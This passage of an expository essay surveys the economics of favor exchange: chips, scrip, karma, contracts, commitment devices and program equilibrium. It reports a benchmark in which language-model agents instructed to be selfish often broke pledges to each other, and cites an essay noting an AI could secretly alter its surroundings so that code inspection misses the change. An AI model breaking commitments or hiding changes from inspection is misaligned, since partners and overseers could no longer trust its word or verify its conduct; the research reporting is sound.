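| 1 | A | A helps B | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Nobody | Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | A | A helps B | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | A | A works at home | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | B | B helps A | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | B | B helps A | 2 | 2 |

In week 2, B doesn't know whether A hid a spare day, and doesn't need to, because A earns no chip either way. The loss comes in week 4, when A's day produces 1 at home instead of the 3 it would have produced on B's field.

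Four chips can be divided between the two farmers in five ways, and Olszewski and Safronov show that all five are equally common in the long run. One farmer or the other therefore has no chips in two weeks out of five, on average. In those weeks, the farmer with all the chips keeps any spare day, while the other still gives theirs away. Overall, the farmers keep one spare day in five. If they start with n chips each, they keep a fraction 1/(2n + 1) of spare days.

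A gives up the day in week 1 because the chip is worth more than the day. For very patient players, Olszewski and Safronov's solution puts the value of a player's k-th chip at

[(2n − k + 1)γ + k]/(2n + 1),

in the same units as a single week's payoff. With two chips each and γ = 3, a farmer's first chip is worth 2.6, the second 2.2, the third 1.8 and the fourth 1.4. All four values exceed the 1 that A would gain by staying at home.

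More chips would mean fewer wasted days, but the value of the last chip falls toward 1 as the number of chips grows. Even slight impatience then makes that chip not worth earning. Solving the same equations exactly for the two farmers gives the minimum patience needed for each number of chips.

| Chips each | Spare days that stay at home in the long run | Smallest weekly δ at which the chips work |
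|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1 in 7 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1 in 21 | 0.997 |

Kawahara (2019), in *The Chip Strategies Approximately Achieve Efficiency at the Optimal Rate*, works out this trade-off in general. As players become more patient, the loss under the best number of chips shrinks in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ, so halving the loss requires cutting 1 − δ to a quarter of its value. No equilibrium in which players act only on what both can see shrinks the loss at a faster rate, though more elaborate accounts can still make the loss smaller at any given level of patience.

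### Debts that shrink by themselves

In a simple chip system, a favor is always worth one chip, and a chip never loses its value. *Trading Favors* (Hauser and Hopenhayn, 2008) relaxes both rules. In its best equilibria, players earn less extra credit for another favor the more they are already entitled to. The indebted player's position also improves during periods without favors, which Hauser and Hopenhayn call forgiveness. They solved the model numerically, and Olszewski and Safronov describe the gains over simple chips as quite large for some parameter values.

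In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013) explain why a debt should shrink while neither player helps the other. In their model, a player can give part of a favor, such as half a spare day. Suppose A owes B. If A has a spare day next week, A must give B all of it. If a week passes in which nobody helps, they imagine A remarking, "what have you done for me lately?", and A can then settle the debt with less than a full day. After two such weeks, A can settle it with even less.

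The decay discourages the creditor from hiding chances to help. While A is in debt, B may also have spare days, and B is supposed to give up part of each. B could hide them and wait for A to return the favor. But a week in which B hides a spare day looks the same as a week in which nobody had one, and A's debt shrinks in every such week, so B has a reason to keep helping. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell compare this with a simpler arrangement in which a player waits for one favor to be returned before doing another, and debts never shrink. For an intermediate range of discount factors, the simpler arrangement is the best possible with chips, and its total payoff is strictly lower than with decay.

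Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell also consider replacing debts with a shared punishment, like the one in Levin's example, which a week without help may trigger. This comes close to the best possible result when quiet weeks are very rare, but when they are common, cooperation may not be worth having. Combining shared punishment with shrinking debts does better than shrinking debts alone for many parameter values. In the first week of the combined method, which they call a honeymoon, neither farmer owes anything, so both can offer a full day. If neither turns up, both suffer a punishment, and if one does, they start keeping accounts.

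### Unequal needs and finer differences

Olszewski and Safronov prove that simple chip strategies can get arbitrarily close to full efficiency if the players are patient enough and have enough chips. Their proof is limited to exactly two players in symmetrical positions, each with two possible private states, such as hungry and not hungry. Under further conditions on how the players treat someone who has run out of chips, it also covers states that persist over time, as when someone who is busy this week will probably be busy next week.

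The result fails if one player needs favors more often. Suppose two people share one apple a day. On some days player 1 wants it more, on the others player 2 does, and only player 1 knows which kind of day it is. If player 1 wants it more on two days out of three, player 1 keeps running out of chips. On about a quarter of days, the chip balance then determines who gets the apple, regardless of who wants it more. Adding chips doesn't help, because player 1 spends them faster than they come back. The remedy is to toss a coin that both players can see each time player 1 would owe a chip, and charge the chip only on heads. Chips then flow equally in both directions. A difference in how *much* each player gains from the apple doesn't cause this problem, provided that both need it equally often.

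Chips also handle finer differences in need poorly. If each player values the apple at 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, giving it to whoever values it more would produce an average of 22/9, or about 2.44, a day, while tossing a coin would produce 2. Simple chips can't do better than the coin. Making the probability that a chip changes hands depend on what the players announce does better, but still falls short of 22/9, however patient the players are.

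### Whether people keep such accounts

In *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*, Degan, Li and Xie (2024) had 194 people play a related game in pairs. In every round, each person could do the other a favor worth 10 points. The favor cost the giver either 1 point or a high amount, which was 11 points in some sessions and 15 in others. Each person had the low cost with probability 0.45, but the two never had it in the same round. Neither person saw the other's cost. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.85.

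People did favors 53.8 percent of the time when the cost was low and 10.9 percent of the time when it was high. Pairs scored 63 on average, on a scale where doing only the high-cost favors scores 0 and doing only the low-cost ones scores 100. This average somewhat overstates how well the subjects did, because a pair that never did any favors would score about 12 when the high cost is 11, and about 40 when it is 15.

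Degan and colleagues estimated which strategies best explained the choices. Strategies equivalent to one or two chips each accounted for 12 to 39 percent of behavior, depending on the version of the game. Never helping accounted for 19 to 52 percent, and helping whenever the cost was low, whatever the balance of favors, accounted for 15 to 42 percent. This third strategy isn't an equilibrium, because a player could pretend that every favor had a high cost and the partner could never prove otherwise. Some people therefore seem to have helped without keeping a strict account and without exploiting their partner's inability to check the cost.

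In half of the versions, the screen showed the current balance of favors in large type. Subjects could already work out the balance from the history on the screen, but showing it raised the share of chip-like behavior by about ten percentage points.

Almost no players used one stricter kind of account, in which a player who has received the maximum number of favors must repay at once, even if the cost of repaying is high. With a high cost of 11 and a limit of one favor, this strategy is an equilibrium and would earn each player about 3.9 points a round, compared with 2.9 for the equivalent chip strategy. Players apparently preferred to let the creditor stop doing favors until the debtor could repay at a low cost.

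### From chips to money

Chips work between two people because each can remember the balance. A village of a hundred people has 4,950 pairs, and most pairs will seldom need each other's help at the right moment. Olszewski and Safronov point out that when several people help several others, somebody must also decide who should hand over a chip and who should get one.

*A model of informal favor exchange on networks* (Masson, Choi and colleagues, 2018) offers one solution, a common norm that everyone must do any favor that costs less than a set amount. The community excludes those who refuse, and also those who won't join in excluding them. But this norm depends on the community knowing what a favor would have cost, which Möbius assumed people can't see.

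The other solution is to let chips circulate. Narayana Kocherlakota's *Money Is Memory* (1998) explains why this works by comparing economies in which people carry intrinsically worthless tokens with economies in which everyone knows the full history of the people they deal with, directly or indirectly. Kocherlakota proved that a group with these histories can achieve anything that a group with tokens can. If C holds a token, C probably got it by helping someone, so D can help C in return without asking whom C helped or when. But a group with tokens can't always achieve what a group with full histories can, because tokens don't record everything, such as whether C once cheated.

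Computer scientists call this kind of private currency scrip and have studied it as a way to get strangers on file-sharing networks to serve one another. In *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012), Ian Kash, Eric Friedman and Joseph Halpern analyze a large group in which a randomly chosen person needs a service each round, and anyone able to provide it can volunteer to do so for one token. They look for threshold equilibria, in which each person volunteers only when holding fewer than a certain number of tokens.

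A rough calculation shows where a threshold comes from. Suppose that helping takes 1 unit of effort and getting help today is worth 3 units. Help at the next time of need is worth 0.8 times as much as help today, help at the time of need after that is worth 0.8² times as much, and so on. Someone with no tokens would spend a new one at the next time of need, so it is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. A fourth token is worth 3 × 0.8⁴, or about 1.23, which is still more than the effort of helping. A fifth is worth only 0.98, so a person with four tokens stops volunteering. The chance to earn more tokens in the meantime can only lower this threshold.

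If people are patient enough and the group is large enough, an equilibrium with a positive threshold exists. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody accepts tokens because nobody else does. With very few tokens per person, many people who need help can't pay for it. Adding tokens makes the group better off until everyone feels they have enough and nobody volunteers, which crashes the system. The best supply is just below that point. Generous members can bring the crash closer, since people who expect free help have less reason to earn tokens.

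In the 1970s, members of a babysitting cooperative in Washington paid each other in scrip. Joan and Richard Sweeney, who were members, described how couples stayed home to save their scrip, which left other couples with few chances to earn any. The cooperative issued more scrip, and members began going out. It later issued too much, and sitters became scarce.

### Karma

Karma systems let people bid for help, so they can show how badly they need it today, which they can't do when the price is fixed at one token. Each member has credits that can't be bought or sold. When two people want the same thing, the higher bidder gets it and pays the bid, and the system divides the payments among all members. The total number of credits never changes, so the scheme can run forever. American food banks already use a similar system. They bid "shares" for donated food, and each day's payments are returned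 to all of them.

In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 400 people recruited online, in groups of 20. Each person started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. In each of 50 rounds, the software paired people at random and told each person privately how urgent their need was. The need was worth 5 points half the time and 1 point otherwise in half of the groups, and 9 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise in the rest. Some groups could bid any number of credits they had, and others chose between two bids.

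In both versions, random allocation would give each person an average of 1.5 points a round. Always serving the more urgent need would give 2 points in the first version and 2.25 in the second. Ninety percent of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the rest had stopped bidding. People whose bids were off by one credit on average still got close to the benefits of equilibrium play, and those whose bids were off by three or four still gained. Participants' main mistake was to bid too much when they needed little. None of the four combinations did significantly better than the rest, though there was weak evidence in favor of the one with rare, severe needs and two possible bids.

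These results are an encouraging sign that ordinary people can manage a balance. They are not evidence either way on whether people would repay a favor, because the software collected every bid and gave the resource to the winner, so a loser could not refuse to yield.

### A market next door

Money also affects the favors that people still exchange in person. In a 1996 model by the economist Rachel Kranton, some people trade favors with a regular partner and others buy and sell for money with strangers. People with a regular partner don't have to search for someone to trade with, but they could get a wider variety of goods on the market. Someone who cheats a partner can turn to the market afterwards, so losing the partner is a weaker punishment when the market is better.

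In the farmers' yearly game without a market, B repays if δ is at least 1/3. Suppose instead that after cheating A, B could earn m a year in the market, compared with 2 a year from cooperating with A. B then repays only if 1 ≤ δ(2 − m)/(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 1/(3 − m). The threshold rises to 1/2 when m is 1 and to about 0.91 when m is 1.9.

Kranton also argued that both systems sustain themselves. When most people deal with regular partners, the market is thin and finding a trade there takes a long time. People who cheat their partners therefore have poor alternatives, and personal exchange survives even where everyone would gain from a larger market. When most people use the market, cheats do well there, so personal exchange breaks down even where it would have served people better.

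*Substitutability in Favor Exchange* (Çelebi, 2024) models people who can turn to several partners for the same favor, so the value of each tie depends on the whole network. When people in the model differ, they tend to form ties with others like themselves, and inequality grows.

### A debt to nobody in particular

When A and B exchange chips only with each other, each favor creates a debt from one to the other. Once tokens circulate more widely, a favor no longer creates a debt between the two people involved. In *Lorxus Favors*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a writer called Lorxus describes issuing favor tokens and urging people to pass them on to one another. Lorxus had put 68 into circulation, which had enabled perhaps 200 trades. Lorxus always owes the favor to whoever holds the token.

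A scrip system has no particular debtor either. Suppose A harvests B's corn and earns a token. A week later A needs help, but B has plenty of tokens and would rather rest. B breaks no rule by refusing, because the token gave A a fair chance of finding somebody willing to work, not a claim on B.

A balance also omits the specific thing a person owes. A day of work in a storm and a day of light weeding both count as one chip. Karma bids can distinguish the two by the size of the bid, but no number of credits can record that B promised to bring the cart on Tuesday. This omission is part of why tokens are useful, since D can accept one from C without investigating C's past dealings.

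The way favors are recorded also affects whether a creditor can forgive a debt. In the models of Hauser and Hopenhayn and of Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, A's debt shrinks on a schedule that both farmers expect, whether A was ill or idle, so B never decides to forgive it. In the two-farmer chip system, a creditor could cancel a debt by handing back a chip, but a selfish one wouldn't, because even a fourth chip is worth 1.4. With circulating tokens, B owes nothing to A in particular, so even a generous A has no debt to forgive. A could give B a token, which B could use to pay C for help, or destroy the token, which would leave the village with one fewer and release B from nothing.

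## The view that obligations need enforcement: commitment devices and contracts

Suppose farmer B is about to leave the district for good, so neither next year's harvest nor a stock of chips gives B a reason to repay. A could still safely help B if B had signed an agreement that a court would enforce wherever B went. On the view that obligations need enforcement, a promise matters strategically only if it changes what the promisor can do later or the payoff from doing it, and any other promise is cheap talk.

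The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic statement of this view in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, and Schelling explained why it is one: "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." A corporation needs that power to borrow money, because lenders want to be able to enforce repayment. Schelling also described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise never to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. The prisoner's best hope may be to commit a disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him into silence.

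Schelling distinguished promises from other commitments by who can cancel them. A promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who can release the promisor. He also gave an example of a commitment that the other party cannot cancel. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works because the seller cannot cancel it, although the seller might find the third party and offer a small sum to call it off.

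### A penalty in the farmers' game

Suppose that before the harvest B signs a contract to pay A an amount t if A helps and B doesn't repay. With t at 1.5, the game becomes:

| | B repays if helped | B does not repay |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| A refuses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The penalty works like k, B's loss from failing to repay in an earlier version of the game. B repays whenever t is more than 1, so A helps and both farmers end with 2. B never has to pay the penalty and is better off for having agreed to it.

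But A can read a contract, whereas A could only guess at k, which depended on B's feelings. Any payment would also go to A, so A can release B by not collecting it.

A larger penalty matters only when something tempts B away. If the stranger again offers B other work that day for a net gain of 2, t must exceed 3 to keep B in A's field, but A would then prefer that B fail. If t is exactly 3, A ends with 2 whatever B does, and B leaves only for work that brings a net gain of more than 2, which is also when B's leaving raises the two farmers' combined gain. Legal economists call this efficient breach. It treats the promise as a choice between doing the work and paying the penalty, which is hard to reconcile with Raz's claim that a promise excludes such calculations.

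### Offers to pay

B's contract was one-sided because only B could cheat. In most work on contracts, all players act at the same time and any of them can cheat. Suppose each farmer must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to spend a day working on the other's field. Each gets 2 if both help and 0 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each farmer does better by not helping, whatever the other does.

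*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that people who can write binding contracts at no cost may still reach an outcome that leaves further gains to share, contrary to what many economists, following Ronald Coase, expect. In the model, each player first announces binding payments to the others, which can depend on what anyone does in the game, and then they play it.

In one of their examples, two people can each contribute to a public good. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one does, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. The obvious solution is for each to promise to pay the other 2 for contributing, but the first player can do better by instead offering the second slightly more than 1 for every contribution that either of them makes. The first player then won't contribute, because doing so would mean making an extra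 payment. The second player still contributes and ends up with just above 0, while the first gets almost 3. The second player could do the same, but they can't both get nearly 3 because the total never exceeds 4, so no pair of definite offers is stable. In the only equilibria, the players choose their offers at random and lose some of the possible gain.

The farmers do better because, for A to stay at home while B works, A must pay B at least 1 for a day of work worth 3 to A. This leaves A with no more than the 2 A would get from mutual help. Jackson and Wilkie analyze the same game with 1 added to every payoff and find that binding offers can sustain cooperation there. So whether voluntary side payments succeed can depend on the exact payoffs, even when two games have the same temptations.

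A third person makes cooperation easier to sustain. With two players, A can promise to pay B a large sum if A cheats, but B can undo this commitment by promising to refund the money. If A promises the same sum to both B and C, B would have to refund twice what B received to undo it. The third person can also be a bystander who holds a deposit. The order of the offers may matter too. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds more efficient equilibria, of a certain type, when two players take turns making offers, although Jackson and Wilkie think the order makes little difference.

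### Mediators, conditional commitments and readable programs

Players can also let a mediator decide for them. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable party that offers to play on people's behalf by a rule fixed in advance, but can't force anyone to accept. The farmers' mediator could follow the rule "if both delegate, send both to help, and if only one does, keep that one at home." If A delegates, B gets 2 by delegating too and at most 0 otherwise. If A doesn't, B loses nothing by delegating. Monderer and Tennenholtz look for arrangements that remain stable even if players can leave in groups. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside learning agents, rewarding it for the group's total payoff while encouraging the agents to cooperate through it.

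Without a mediator, each farmer could make a commitment that depends on the other's, but this easily becomes circular. If A commits to help exactly when B helps, and B commits to help exactly when A doesn't, no pair of actions satisfies both. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids the problem with devices that respond to the other player's device rather than to their action. Each farmer might choose the device "help if the other chose this device too, and otherwise stay at home." If both do, neither gains by switching to another device.

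Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-person game, such devices can sustain every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. The players can always decline to commit. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this result does not determine what each player owes. The farmers could also commit to A always helping and B helping only when a coin lands heads, which gives A an average payoff of 0.5 and B 2.5. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result to players with private information, provided the agreement gives them no reason to misrepresent it.

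Software agents could read each other's commitments directly. In program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that receives the other's code as input. A's program might be "if the other program is identical to this one, help, and otherwise stay at home." If B submits the same program, both help. But an extra space in B's copy would end cooperation.

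Programs that simulate each other are less fragile, but two of them could simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld solved this with a program that helps without simulating with a small probability, such as 0.05, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The simulations then eventually stop, and two such programs always help each other. A program that always stays at home gets help only one time in twenty, for an average payoff of 0.15 instead of 2.

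All four methods move the problem of trust somewhere else.

| Method | What must be visible | What must hold firm |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty or side payment | The offers, and afterwards what each player did | Collection of the money, by a court or the holder of a deposit |
| Mediator | To the mediator, who has delegated | The mediator's rule, and its control over those who delegated |
| Conditional commitment | Which device each player chose | Each device, once chosen |
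| Program equilibrium | The full code of each program | The link between the submitted code and what the agent does |

Current AI systems fit the last row badly. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might bind themselves, points out that large learned systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains. An agent could also secretly change something in its surroundings and then rebuild itself in a readable form, and an inspection of its code would miss the change.

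### Contracts between learning agents

Penalties require less insight into the other agent, since they depend only on what it does. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) added them to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several software agents learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward. In Cleanup, one of the paper's test games, agents get a reward for eating apples, but apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a nearby river, and clearing it earns no reward. Selfish agents go for the apples and leave the river dirty.

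Christoffersen and colleagues add a stage before a Markov game, which is a game where the current state contains everything that matters for what follows. In this stage, one agent proposes a contract, a rule for transferring reward between agents based on the state and everyone's actions. The contract can also include a transfer on signing. If every agent accepts, they play the original game with the transfers in force. Otherwise, they play it without the transfers. Agents remain free to take any action under a contract. In the game Cleanup, for example, a contract can have one agent give another some reward for each piece of waste it clears.

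Their theorem states that with a rich enough set of possible contracts, *every* subgame-perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game produces the highest total reward the agents could achieve together. A set is rich enough if it includes every rule with transfers of up to R/(1 − δ), where R is the largest reward possible in one step. No agent could earn more than that in the whole game, so a penalty of that size deters any breach.

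The farmers' game shows how the proof works. Without a contract both get 0, and by helping each other they produce 4 in total. If A proposes the contract, A can't get more than 4, because B will reject anything that leaves B below 0. A can get the full 4 by combining a heavy penalty for not helping with a fee of 2 that B pays on signing. B gets 0 whether or not B signs, but in equilibrium B must accept, so the farmers help each other and A gets all 4. If B refused a fee of 2, A could ask for 1.99, which B would accept, but 1.999 would be better still, so A would have no best offer, which is impossible in equilibrium.

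Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this division can be unfair. A designer could cap the transfers, though this might reduce the total. The theorem also requires every agent to see the state and all actions, although a smaller set of contracts is enough if the next state always reveals who deviated. Only one agent may propose contracts. If two can, an agent may use its own contract to steer the game toward a state in which it can demand more when the other proposes. Jackson and Wilkie's players face a similar problem because each tries to manipulate the game through its own offers.

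Christoffersen and colleagues had groups of two, four and eight agents play five games, and compared contracts with selfish training, voluntary gifts of reward, and a central controller that chose everyone's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts reached the best possible total reward for all group sizes. In larger games of Cleanup, ordinary training with contracts fell behind, possibly because the proposer settled on poor terms before the others had learned to respond to good ones. The researchers solved this by having agents practice under random contracts before learning which to propose and accept. With this method, contracts matched or beat the central controller in nearly all of the complex games. The exception was a game of harvesting apples with two agents, who had so much room that selfish training did best.

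These contracts were much simpler than the ones in the theorem. The researchers had already decided what each contract would reward or punish, so the agents only had to learn the value of one number, such as the payment per piece of waste.

### CT-Bench

Language-model agents can negotiate the terms themselves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested this with CT-Bench, a two-player game on a board of 16 squares. Both players start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of its color. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the green corners. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and otherwise gets nothing.

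Wyse and colleagues call 20 of the 80 boards mutually dependent, meaning that each player needs exactly two chips from the other. Both players can finish alone on another 20 boards, and only the red player can on the remaining 40.

In the main version, players pledge to pay for a certain number of each other's future moves and can't swap chips on the spot. When a payment is due, the player who pledged it decides whether to pay. The instructions described each model as a selfish agent that cared only about its own score, so the results describe how models behave under pressure to break their word.

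Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, naming the squares that each would pay for. They used two enforced versions, which differed in how the terms were recorded. In the coded version, another language model, the judge, turned the agreement into a structured list, both players approved it, and the software made the payments. A player who couldn't pay scored zero. In the natural-language version, the same judge reread the negotiation at every move, and the software made the payment if the judge decided that the agreement covered the move.

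The table covers all 80 boards. The last three columns show how often both players reached the goal.

| Model | Pledges broken, no contract | No contract | Coded contract | Natural-language contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% | 55% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 44% | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% | 65% |
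| Qwen3 30B | 94% | 26% | 68% | 29% |

Coded contracts greatly helped GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models but did little for the others. Broken pledges can't fully explain the difference, because Scout broke over half of its pledges and gained nothing from a coded contract, while GPT-4.1 broke fewer than a quarter and gained a lot. Negotiating square by square may also have helped some models plan.

On the mutually dependent boards, both players finished 61 percent of the time with no contract, 79 percent with a coded one and 46 percent with a natural-language one. Judging errors don't seem to explain the last figure, since only three of the 1,155 moves that the judge approved under contracts were mistakes. Both kinds of contract also covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four between them, so they still had to make further pledges. They proposed 3.0 further arrangements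 per game and accepted 1.4 under coded contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under natural-language ones. Models that declined to trade cited the existing contract 94 percent of the time when it was in natural language and 74 percent when it was in code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on a loosely worded agreement that wasn't enough for them to finish.

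A third kind of contract let players promise each other a share of their points for finishing, much like the side payments in Jackson and Wilkie's model. It barely changed how often both players finished. When only the red player could finish alone, these deals were often lopsided. In those games, coded contracts over squares mainly helped the weaker player, whose average score rose by 68 percent.

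Most games paired a model with a copy of itself. Five of the six models played each board only once under each kind of contract. GPT-4.1 played each five times, and the ranking of the contracts held, although its finishing rate with natural-language contracts moved by ten percentage points. All six models date from 2025 and are well behind the best current ones. (A separate benchmark, CoopEval, compares contracts with other ways of getting language models to cooperate.)

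In a smaller set of games on mutually dependent boards, GPT-4.1 played against Qwen3 30B. When Qwen moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 pledges, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2, the kind of result Hume's farmers feared. When a coded contract made the pledges binding, both averages rose, Qwen's to 65.2 and GPT-4.1's to 48.5.

### Gaps in the contract, and the cost of checking

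The CT-Bench board never changes and both players can see all of it, so a contract can cover everything that matters with a short list of squares. Wyse and colleagues note that coded contracts may do worse where nobody can foresee every outcome. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves out some situations that could arise.

Suppose B has contracted to work one day for A. After A has brought in B's corn, a storm flattens A's field, and saving any of the crop now takes two days' work. B offers the second day for 3, the full value of the crop to A. If A pays, A ends with −1, the same as if B had cheated, although B has not broken the contract. This is the hold-up problem, and a farmer who expects it may refuse to help.

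The farmers could add a clause about storms, but then they would need another about broken legs. They could also agree to fine whoever exploits a gap in the contract. Baliga and Sjöström point out that renegotiation is less of a problem if the fines go to a third party, even one who doesn't know what happened. But as with Schelling's bet, the third party must not be open to a private deal.

Enforcement also depends on whether A can prove a breach. If A can prove one only with probability q, B repays only if q × t is more than 1. When A can prove one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10. If B owns nothing but the harvest, which is worth 3, no contract will make B repay unless A can prove more than one breach in three. Schelling made both points, noting that a contractor with no assets can't make a convincing promise to pay damages, and that a politician who buys a vote in a secret ballot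 can't see how the voter voted, so he may have to make the payment depend on his winning the election.

Schelling also suggested dividing a large exchange into small steps, so that neither side ever risks much. Two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross, on condition that the other gives too, can take turns giving small amounts. The farmers can't do this, because one field ripens before the other.

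AI agents might need more resources to check each other's sincerity than they would gain by cooperating. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a far more capable system that several agents would build together to judge whether each of them was sincere. The gains from the agreements it made possible would have to exceed the resources needed to run it, and the essay presents this as uncertain.

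### Complying without honoring

A selfish B repays only to avoid the penalty of 1.5, and would stay at home without it. In the model of Christoffersen and colleagues, the penalty is part of the reward that agents maximize, "so there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract." An agent trained this way learns which actions earn the most reward under the contract, but nothing in its training distinguishes a debt to A from a tax on staying at home.

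Schelling might have accepted this. The philosopher Fileva observes that moral accounts of commitment and Hobbes's account based on self-interest both address the question "Should I keep a promise made?" She sets Schelling's conception apart from both. Schelling's essay is about how people make others believe what they will do. For that purpose, a penalty that leaves B no real choice is better than a good character that A can't inspect.

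For many purposes, compliance is also all the creditor needs. A wants the corn brought in, and a company whose software agent buys parts from another company's agent wants the parts. GPT-4.1's average score rose from 3.2 to 48.5 even though its partner's character did not improve. Enforcement also works between strangers and between agents built in entirely different ways, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a machine can have a sense of duty.

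The reply is convincing as long as the contract covers the case, A can prove a breach and B can pay. In the storm, the contract sets no price for the second day. B will charge 3 if B cares only about payoffs, but might do the work for nothing if B remembers that A brought in the corn and expected help in return.

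## The view that people prefer to keep their word: guilt and the promise experiments

If B does the second day's work in the storm for nothing, neither the contract nor next year's harvest explains why. Many behavioral economists would explain it by B's preferences. They would say that B finds it unpleasant to break a promise, and that this unpleasantness belongs in B's payoff along with the corn and the labor. The loss k that B suffered for failing to repay, in an earlier version of the farmers' game, was a preference of this kind, but it left open whether B dislikes breaking a promise as such or disappointing A. The two usually go together, and since 2006 economists have designed a series of experiments to separate them.

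### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

A's disappointment depends on what A expected, but in an ordinary game B's payoff from cheating A is the same whether A was sure of repayment or never counted on it. In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which a player's payoff can also depend on beliefs, including beliefs about what other players believe. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg later used this framework to define guilt for games in general, and extended it so that payoffs can depend on beliefs that change during play.

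In the farmers' game, let τ be B's estimate of the probability that A assigned to repayment. A day's work from B is worth 3 to A, so B believes that A expected 3τ on average. If B stays at home, A gets none of it. A guilt-averse B loses θ for each unit of this disappointment, where θ is B's sensitivity to guilt. Cheating then gives B 3 − 3θτ and repaying gives 2, so B repays if 3θτ is at least 1. If θ is 0.5, τ must be at least 2/3.

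A farmer who dislikes the act of breaking a promise instead loses a fixed amount k by breaking one. If k is large enough, the farmer repays A even if A never believed the promise.

In an equilibrium of a psychological game, players' strategies must be optimal and their beliefs must be correct. *Whataboutism* (2026), which models people who answer criticism by pointing at the critic's own side, uses the version of this equilibrium that corresponds to subgame perfection. In this version, players maximize their payoffs at every point in the game, and those payoffs are calculated from the beliefs that the equilibrium strategies produce.

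With a θ of 0.5, the farmers' single game has three such equilibria. In the first, A is sure of repayment. Guilt would lower B's payoff from cheating by 1.5, so B repays and both get 2. In the second, A expects no repayment, so B can cheat without guilt and A is right to refuse to help. In the third, A puts the chance of repayment at 2/3, B is indifferent between repaying and cheating, and B repays two times in three. Helping still gives A an average payoff of 1.

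B may be able to rule out the second equilibrium. A selfish A helps only if A thinks the chance of repayment is at least one third, so B can infer from A's help that τ is at least 1/3 and that cheating would lower B's own payoff by at least θ through guilt. If θ is greater than 1, B will therefore repay, and an A who knows this will help. (*Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) builds the same inference into a model of trust.) If θ is below 1/3, B cheats even an A who is certain of repayment.

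Between those two values, a promise can determine whether B repays. If B promises to repay and A believes it, τ rises and B knows that it has risen, so the guilt from cheating now outweighs the gain. The promise changes the players' beliefs, though the payoffs for any given beliefs stay the same. But if A regards all promises as empty, τ stays at zero and B breaks the promise without guilt, which confirms A's belief. A fixed k of 1 or more avoids this circularity, because B will repay after making the promise, whatever A thinks of it.

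### A message on a sheet of paper

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested guilt aversion on 230 pairs of people in California. In each pair, A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or trust B. If A trusted B, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 unless it came up 1. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1. In some sessions, B could first write A a message.

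Messages from B raised the share of Bs who chose to roll from 44 to 67 percent, and the share of As who trusted B from 56 to 74 percent. In a version where staying out gave both players $7, messages raised the share of Bs who rolled from 25 to 49 percent. Letting A write to B instead had no clear effect. Across both versions in which B could write, 79 percent of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of those who made no promise.

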